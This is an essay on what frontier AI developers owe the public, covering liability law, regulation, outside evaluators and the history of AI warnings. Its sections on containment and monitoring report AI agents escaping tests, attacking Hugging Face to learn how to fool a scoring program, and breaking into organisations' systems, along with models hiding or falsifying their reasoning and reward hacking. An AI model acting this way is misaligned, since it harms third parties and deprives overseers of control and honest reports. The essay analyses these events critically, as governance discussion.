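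The history of AI companies gives some reason to doubt that careful newcomers slow development down. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, so they started a competitor in 2015. Distrust of OpenAI then led some of its former staff to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk to found xAI in 2023. Each group could believe it would be more careful than the company it distrusted, but they couldn't all be the most careful, and each new company added a competitor. By September 2026, Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up.

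We can't know whether the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic made things worse, because we can't know how the last ten years would have gone without either company. Google had the money to develop AI quickly without encouragement from OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made its models better.

Amodei argues that Anthropic has made the world safer than it would be if the company didn't exist. He thinks the danger from AI depends heavily on how people build it, and that a successful company can change how the whole industry builds it. Other developers can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Good researchers prefer to work for responsible companies, so competitors have to become more responsible to attract them. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few conversations, he writes, the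 other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Well-made AI may also be one of the best defences against carelessly made AI. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top" and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow it.

Some evidence supports Amodei. Within a day or so of Anthropic's commitment, Altman promised to admit evaluators, which is the kind of imitation Amodei describes. But an earlier attempt to set an example failed. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot, Claude, ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway.

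Amodei concedes that his strategy has a tension. A company can do more to improve other companies' practices if it is in the lead, but being ahead also "accelerates the field". He also concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could therefore set a good example from second place and put less pressure on everyone else to hurry. He also worries that some recruits may praise a safety practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give its competitors a false idea of what attracts talent.

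Amodei's defence requires a company to do more than be more careful than its competitors. It also has to make them safer, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that four competitors each build a model with a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a total of about 8 in 1,000. A fifth company is twice as careful and adds only 1 in 1,000. To leave the world safer, its example has to cut the competitors' risk by more than an eighth. If its presence also makes them hurry, which raises their risk by a tenth, it has to cut that higher risk by more than a fifth. Such cuts are possible, and they become easier with more competitors to influence, but nobody has measured how much a careful company's example reduces its competitors' risk or how much its presence raises it.

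The defence also depends on who the less careful competitor is. American developers often name China, but Häggström points out that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be any more eager than American ones to destroy the world. People may have other good reasons for not wanting an authoritarian government to lead in AI, but those concern how the government would use AI, not whether it would be more likely to lose control of it.

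### Szilard and Rotblat

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had an unusually good case for "better us than them". In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, asked physicists in other countries not to publish experiments that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed. That summer Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, and he later worked on the American project.

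By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten, and Szilard tried to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan. In July he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it unless Japan had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. The petition never reached Truman, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left for Britain in December. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

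Rotblat's departure doesn't seem to have delayed the bomb, which the project tested less than seven months later. It also had few of the side effects that Glover hoped for, because the authorities had made Rotblat agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. If we judge only by the difference he made at Los Alamos, he might as well have stayed. But he had accepted the work for one reason, and once that reason no longer applied, he had no justification for taking part.

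Staying allowed Szilard to organise a petition from inside, though the petition achieved no more at the time than Rotblat's departure did. Both choices are defensible. It is harder to defend colleagues who had joined to beat Hitler to the bomb and carried on once he was no longer building one, without asking whether they still should. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that many had stayed out of scientific curiosity, to see whether the bomb would work.

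Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, so for more than two years the Allies were racing a competitor that had largely dropped out. They could not easily have known this during the war. AI developers can find out much more about one another, and those who say they are racing someone less careful have to keep checking that the other company is still both close behind and less careful.

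## What do developers owe once the work is under way?

A developer with a good reason to carry on still has to decide how much care to take. In 1980 James Miller, a squatter in Birmingham, fell asleep while smoking and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson in 1983. He had started the fire by accident, but once he noticed it he had a duty to do what he could, such as calling the fire brigade. People who create a danger generally owe more than bystanders do, so developers can hardly argue that they owe less because of the dangers they have already created.

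Since nobody can make AI free of risk, developers can't have a duty to do so, but they can have a duty to take proper care. French lawyers distinguish this kind of duty from a duty to achieve a result. A removal firm has to deliver the piano, for example, while a surgeon has to take precautions such as washing her hands but doesn't have to save the patient, because no surgeon could guarantee that.

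### The Hand formula

American lawyers often explain proper care with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had been ashore since the day before, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. In his 1947 judgment, Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the loss (L). Someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

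B < P × L

Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $50 million safeguard would prevent it. The expected loss is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

This is twice the cost of the safeguard, so the developer has to install it. A developer that left it out couldn't defend itself by saying that AI always carries risk, because it could have avoided this risk at a reasonable price.

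The calculation depends on how much of the risk the safeguard removes. A $50 million safeguard that worked only 40 percent of the time would save $40 million on average, so the developer could leave it out. Each extra precaution also tends to achieve less than the last. If a first safeguard cuts the chance of damage to 0.02 percent, the remaining expected loss is $20 million, and a second $50 million safeguard would cost more than it could save. The developer's duty therefore stops short of eliminating all risk. Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" rule requires a little more precaution than this calculation does, because it is weighted towards safety.

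Nobody knows the probabilities this precisely, but a court may not need such precision. The $50 million safeguard is worth buying at any probability above 0.05 percent, so the court would only have to decide whether the risk was above that figure. Developers would also struggle to argue that they couldn't have foreseen a catastrophe. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share sale.

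### Harms too large to pay for

The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only if they can pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion, so the company has a duty to install a $5 billion safeguard. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If it cares only about money, it will leave the safeguard out and risk bankruptcy.

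At the British regulator's old figure of £1 million per death, the loss of all 8.2 billion people comes to £8.2 quadrillion. By Hand's formula, a developer should then spend up to £8.2 billion to cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The formula requires the most care against a harm this large, but extinction would leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case, so somebody has to enforce the precautions beforehand.

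Compulsory insurance helps with smaller disasters. American nuclear plants have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together would cover about $16 billion of damage from an accident. The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts also award extra damages when an AI system does modest harm that could have been catastrophic. If an AI's escape does $1 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the court could add $100 million. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while the company still existed and had money. But judges would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that hadn't happened, and the method works only if small accidents come before a catastrophic one.

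### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. In the classic English case, from 1868, a mill owner had to pay after his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, although he hadn't been careless himself. American courts treat blasting with explosives in much the same way.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the July attack, it would have to show that a careful company would have contained its agents better or noticed them sooner. Most of the evidence for that is on OpenAI's computers. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents did the damage.

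Strict liability also gives companies a reason to avoid activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. Suppose a model would earn its developer $60 million but would do $100 million of damage on average, even after every worthwhile precaution. Under negligence law, a careful developer wouldn't have to pay for that damage, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $40 million and would hold the model back. People who say AI always carries some risk are talking about this remaining damage, and strict liability makes the developer pay for it instead of the victims.

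The best objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the damage but collect only some of the benefits. If users of the same model would gain $80 million more than they paid for it, the model would do $40 million more good than harm, but strict liability would still keep it off the market. It can also be unfair to hold a developer responsible for what other people do. We don't usually make knife manufacturers pay for stabbings. Strict liability is also no better than negligence law at deterring harms too large for the company to pay for.

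These objections are weaker when a model does damage during its developer's own tests. In the July test, no customer was misusing or benefiting from OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI controlled the conditions. There is a good case for strict liability for accidents like this, even if negligence is the fairer standard once customers are using a model.

Amodei prefers liability based on fault, but doesn't think complying with AI regulations should protect a company from being sued. He also thinks liability can't ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. Jensen Huang of Nvidia seems to put more trust in liability. He told an interviewer that AI laboratories would face "incredible" civil and criminal liabilities if their models did damage, but didn't regard fears about AI as a reason for regulation. Relying on liability alone might be adequate for damage a company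 can afford to pay for.

### An experiment on society

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on the public. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. A frontier model is experimental in this sense, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design.

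Van de Poel drew up 16 conditions for such experiments by adapting the rules for medical research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code of the 1940s. Medical researchers may have to rule out experiments likely to kill or disable people, but a new technology can do harm that nobody has thought of, so he asks that people prevent harm as far as reasonably possible and stop or change the experiment if harm occurs.

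Frontier AI fails some of his conditions. One is that the people affected should be able to withdraw, and nobody can withdraw from a risk of extinction. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where employees may also find it hard to opt out. But four of the conditions concern things developers can control, namely containment, monitoring, gradual scaling and the ability to stop.

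Developers failed to contain their models several times in 2026. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in the company's internal software, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents. Its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly given Claude access to the real internet during cybersecurity tests, and Claude broke into three organisations' systems, partly by exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI had reason to put a second barrier behind the first, even though it couldn't repair a flaw it didn't know about, because engineers know that software has undiscovered flaws. Anthropic has less of an excuse, since someone could have checked the internet connection before the tests began.

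Monitoring is getting harder. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning that models write before they act. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it, according to people familiar with the tests. Developers therefore need to watch what models do, such as which files they open and which computers they contact, rather than rely on the models' own accounts. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has introduced a system called Control Room, which tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and lets staff stop them quickly.

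Van de Poel asks people to scale up gradually to learn from small mistakes. OpenAI instead launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would try to break out of its test environment. A trial with 100 agents would have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing this, but a trial with 3,000 would have a 95 percent chance. A developer could therefore start with a few hundred agents, read the records and move on to a few thousand. It would have to check again at each stage, because some behaviour, like organising an attack on a shared message board, may appear only in large groups.

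According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Finally, van de Poel requires that people be both able and willing to stop. OpenAI has shown some willingness by pausing in the summer and by delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. But *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), which draws on published research, a database of incidents and a survey of practitioners, found that companies often abandon AI projects for reasons that have little to do with ethics, including high costs, poor data, weak support from managers and fear of liability. A frontier model that works well and makes money gives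 its developer few such reasons to stop. It would help if developers decided before training starts which test results would end it and who could give the order. Toyota let assembly-line workers pull a cord to stop production when they saw a defect, so that they didn't have to persuade a manager first.

### What the law requires

The table sets out the main legal duties of frontier developers in Europe and in two American states.

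| Law | Dates | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, document safety tests, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
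| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's $1 million fine is unlikely to have much effect on the finances of a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, which earns that amount about every ten minutes. The largest European fine would cost the same company $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

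The EU's code of practice adds deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers who don't sign it have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has guidance on due diligence for AI, with no penalties for companies that ignore it. It follows the steps the OECD has recommended to companies in all industries since 2018. Under the guidance, a company should adopt a policy, look for harms it may cause, prevent or reduce them, check whether that worked, tell the public what it did and help repair any damage. A court might use the guidance as evidence of what a careful company does.

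SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, mainly require openness. A company can largely comply by publishing modest promises and keeping them. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. He also objects to a draft bill Anthropic gave Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei has since written that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed.

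In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for stronger rules modelled on those for aircraft. Outsiders would test each powerful model, and the government could block its release if it posed an unacceptable risk. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. By November, Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use too. That would cover accidents like the one in July, which happened before any release.

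The European Commission may soon test the limits of its existing powers. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked the two developers how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November.

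The AI Act exempts some research done before a model goes on the market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules to a model under test unless it got out and affected the European market. On that reading, two companies could run equally careless tests and only the unlucky one would break the law. It seems fairer to judge each company by its precautions. Article 55 of the Act may allow this, because it requires developers to assess and reduce the risks that arise while they develop their riskiest models. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could count as a failure to do so.

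### Outside evaluators

No American law yet requires developers to admit outside evaluators, but Anthropic has started admitting them. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the company announced on 15 October that six people from METR had company computers, office space and much the same access as its own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may complain publicly if Anthropic removes too much.

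This partly fixes a problem that Amodei had admitted in September. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's permission to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible as the talks went on.

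Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks six people can't audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He welcomes the arrangement as a pilot and wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

A more basic objection is that the companies choose who evaluates them. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, argues that companies shouldn't be the only ones to assess the risks of products they profit from. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and be financially independent of it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Karpf's worry about relying on a company's goodwill remains, because an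 evaluator may want to keep its access or win an invitation from another developer.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Governments could similarly choose the evaluators of AI systems and pay them from a levy on developers. Random assignment would achieve less at first, because few organisations are qualified to do the work, but paying evaluators from a common fund would still make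 them less dependent on each company.

### Doubts inside the companies

Mills's report, published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

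We don't know what share of the staff agrees, and outsiders can't examine the unreleased models. But the report fits what senior people have said openly. Altman, for example, has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

Warnings from staff can also change what a company owes. Suppose managers believe that a model has a 0.01 percent chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so they decide against a $50 million safeguard. If the researchers who tested the model tell them that the chance is closer to 0.1 percent, the expected loss rises to about $100 million, and the managers have to buy the safeguard or have a good reason to think the researchers are wrong. Managers who ignored the warning might be reckless as well as negligent, and American courts can punish recklessness with extra damages.

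Some employees have discussed keeping future frontier models inside their companies. This would make it harder for criminals to use them, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Both companies accept that developers may have to give up revenue for safety, but neither commits to a particular sacrifice.

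### The problem of many hands

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had gone to another post, and the captain assumed they were shut. Managers ashore had dismissed requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were open. An official inquiry blamed the company at every level, but a prosecution for manslaughter collapsed in 1990, largely because prosecutors couldn't identify one senior person who was guilty, as the law required.

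When many people contribute to a disaster, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. AI companies can face the same problem. One team may build a test environment, another may decide how many agents to run, and a third may watch the alerts. Each may assume that the others have made the test safe.

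Assigning duties in advance is more useful than dividing up the blame afterwards, which does little for the victims. One of van de Poel's conditions is that it must be clear who sets up the experiment, who monitors it and who can stop it. British banks have had to do something similar since 2016. They must make a named senior manager responsible for each important function, and regulators can fine managers who fail to take reasonable steps.

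Executives control the budget and the schedule, so they have the main duty to pay for safeguards and to stop when tests go badly. They can't pass this duty to researchers who lack the power to carry it out. Researchers are usually the first to learn of a danger, so they owe their managers an honest account of it and shouldn't approve tests they don't trust. SB 53 gives some protection to people who report a danger to someone outside the company.

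Investors have votes and money, and Anthropic has disclosed the risks to its shareholders in its prospectus. A large fund that threatens to replace a chief executive for delaying a model makes the danger worse. Under the OECD's approach, investors should use whatever influence they have over a company linked to harm, so a large fund should do a lot, while someone with a few shares in a pension need do little.

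Governments have unique duties because only they can bind every company and enforce precautions against harms too large for the courts. Ramos argues that a government that fails to act commits a worse offence than a negligent company. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of AI causing extinction. They reason that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that the human right to life requires governments to protect people from threats. The first premise is open to challenge, since lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. Governments also disagree with their own legislators about what to do. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according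 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Sharing a duty doesn't necessarily reduce what each person owes. If two lifeguards see a child drowning, neither can swim halfway out and wait for the other. A developer that asks Congress for regulation, as Anthropic has, should already be taking the precautions it wants the law to require, at least those that work without its competitors' cooperation.

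## Did the critics speak too late, and how good were their warnings?

People were warning about intelligent machines before anyone could build one, which counters the complaint that critics should have objected sooner, while there was little to stop. But those early warnings rarely included advice on what to do.

### From Butler to Good

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, starts his timeline of such warnings in 1863. That year the English writer Samuel Butler, at least half joking, told readers of a New Zealand newspaper that machines would come to rule us and that we should destroy them all.

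It is also hard to tell how serious the British mathematician Alan Turing was. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, Turing (1951) told a society in Manchester that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control. In a BBC talk that May, he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it within a thousand years, if at all. He didn't ask anyone to stop work on such machines. Some historians treat his remarks as comedy, while others think he hoped clever machines would humble intellectuals.

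The American mathematician Norbert Wiener was more practical. His *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) described a program that learned to beat its programmer at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that machines work so much faster than people that we may not understand what one is doing until it has done the damage. For example, a bottle factory programmed to maximize output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine that is hard to interrupt should be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He also rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster we rush to use new powers, the better.

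Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, published a refutation in Science four months later. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were its programmer's. The press took Wiener's warning seriously and treated him as a better-educated Butler, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. But Samuel's view also had support. In *Will the computer outwit man*, Burck (1964) wrote in Fortune that a computer's conclusions follow logically from its data and program. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's concern "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified".

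Samuel had a point about the computers of his time, which mostly followed rules that people had written. But even then, his own program adjusted its own strategy and found moves he hadn't thought of. His argument applies much less well to frontier models, because nobody writes out their rules.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Turing, is famous for predicting an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. He described it in a paper written in 1965 (Good, 1966), where he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Gizmodo points out that people who quote this often leave out the proviso. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good said that human survival depends on building the machine early. *The human era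 is ending* (Gray, 2023) recounts that he had changed his mind by 1998. He then suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival", and thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over.

### From Bostrom to the 2025 statement

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. He added that it might behave well until it was too strong to stop. The book reached many more people than the earlier warnings had. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". But Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

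The first prominent request for developers to stop came in March 2023, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and for governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't agree quickly. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, but no pause followed, and Musk founded xAI the same year. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and called in Time magazine for shutting everything down, if necessary by bombing data centres.

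In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, repeated its wording at the United Nations that September. The laws that followed were much narrower. Druzin and colleagues report that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with matters such as fraud and cybersecurity, and that the Trump administration revoked it. California's legislature passed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

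The statement of October 2025 went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Hinton, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes its two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Neither condition requires zero risk, but the statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or how to measure it.

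The critics have been asking for a pause since at least 2023. Benson thought that was already too late, but the economist Robin Hanson thought it was too early, writing in May 2023 that "now is not the time to regulate A.I."

### Forecasts that failed

Early warnings aren't worth much if they are wrong. Hanson's remark appears in a column by Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, who thinks doomsayers have a terrible record. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, gives four examples:

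- In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war.
- In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.
- Two years later S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, expected three-quarters of animal species to be extinct by 2000.
- In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences that might include war, starvation and even human extinction.

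Ehrlich and Ripley made forecasts with dates, and those forecasts were badly wrong. Famines in the 1970s killed millions of people, far fewer than Ehrlich predicted.

Russell's case is different, because he gave a probability, and a risk can be real without materialising. Suppose you had been equally inclined to believe Russell, who gave humanity a 25 percent chance of survival, and a sceptic who gave it 95 percent. Since humanity survived, the chance you should now give to Russell's view is

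0.25 / (0.25 + 0.95) ≈ 0.21

Russell has lost credibility, but humanity's survival alone doesn't prove him wrong. He campaigned for disarmament, and if campaigns like his made war less likely, they helped make his forecast fail. A list of extinction forecasts can only contain failures, because nobody would be around to add a correct one.

Bailey claims that people are "terrible at foresight". If so, we shouldn't put much trust in reassuring forecasts either. He found it reassuring that GPT-4 could reason about a topic only when prompted, but three years later hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised an attack that nobody had asked for. His better argument is that OpenAI was right to learn by trial and error, releasing weaker models before stronger ones. This works as long as the errors are small enough to learn from.

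Critics of Amodei prefer the more recent example of GPT-2. In February 2019, when he was OpenAI's research director, the company announced this language model but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, writes in Blaze Media (2026) that GPT-2 now looks primitive and "didn't destroy civilization".

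OpenAI hadn't predicted that it would. The company released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The precaution delayed researchers' access to the full model by about nine months. OpenAI was too worried about GPT-2 but right about where the technology was heading. The harms it feared came later, with better models, and by the end of 2023 people were running hundreds of websites of machine-written news.

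Czerniawski is still right that warnings like this do harm. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever somebody makes toast, the family eventually takes out the battery. Similarly, a developer that calls each new model dangerous and then releases it without disaster teaches the public to ignore the next warning.

### Warnings that came true

Wiener's warning has held up best. His bottle factory does what its owner told it instead of what he wanted, and AI researchers now call a similar failure "reward hacking". Amodei and five colleagues described it in a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They suggested that a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how to fool a scoring program. *An International Agreement* reports that current models tend to exploit unintended solutions and lie to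 users, despite developers' best efforts.

Wiener's worry about speed has also come true, since OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents only after the attack was over. Good's intelligence explosion hasn't happened, but developers already use AI to help build better AI. Good's more hopeful claim, that humanity needed such a machine early to survive, looks less plausible now that humanity has survived 60 years without one.

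None of this confirms the warnings about extinction. An agent that cheats on a test shows that it may disregard what people want, but to kill everyone it would need far greater abilities, and people would have to fail to stop it. Czerniawski thinks the incidents of 2026 point to ordinary faults that companies can fix, such as badly configured test environments. That is partly true of Anthropic's incidents, but he acknowledges that the company's later assessment also found reckless behaviour by the model itself. A badly configured test environment doesn't explain why a model tries to break out of it.

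### False alarms in other industries

The history of AI is too short to show how often warnings about technology turn out to be right, so we look at other industries. The European Environment Agency published two large collections of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, each case study in the first volume had to establish when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it. Britain completed its ban on asbestos in 1999, 101 years after a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the harm from asbestos dust.

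All 14 cases in the first volume were warnings that people had wrongly ignored, so we can't use them to estimate how often warnings are wrong. The editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner fill this gap in the second volume with a chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, based on a 2007 study. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "false alarms", interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged false alarms. They counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk didn't exist. The table gives their verdicts.

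| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The sceptics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

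The other three genuine false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Sceptics evidently make mistakes too, since they counted the hole in the ozone layer and global warming as false alarms.

The count of four genuine false alarms depends heavily on the definition. The MMR scare was false and frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count because no government withdrew the vaccine. Cambridge Network published a criticism of this rule, under which a campaign can't be a false alarm until it succeeds. Counting all the unregulated and uncertain cases as false alarms would raise the share from 5 percent to 53 percent. That is too high, because some of those risks may be real, but the possible range is still very wide. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the 2007 study called some risks "real"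 although nobody had demonstrated any harm. Hansen and Tickner concede that their judgments are partly subjective but are confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

A more basic problem with applying the study's result to AI is that it doesn't show what fraction of warnings are false. The researchers started from a list of complaints about regulation, most of them from a few authors, rather than a list of warnings, and found that few of the complaints were justified. Most of their cases also concern chemicals, foods and medicines, whose effects scientists can study in animals or in people already exposed, which is impossible for human extinction. And the mistakes they found mostly did little harm. Americans could still buy saccharin with a warning label, whereas a long halt to AI might delay cures for millions of people.

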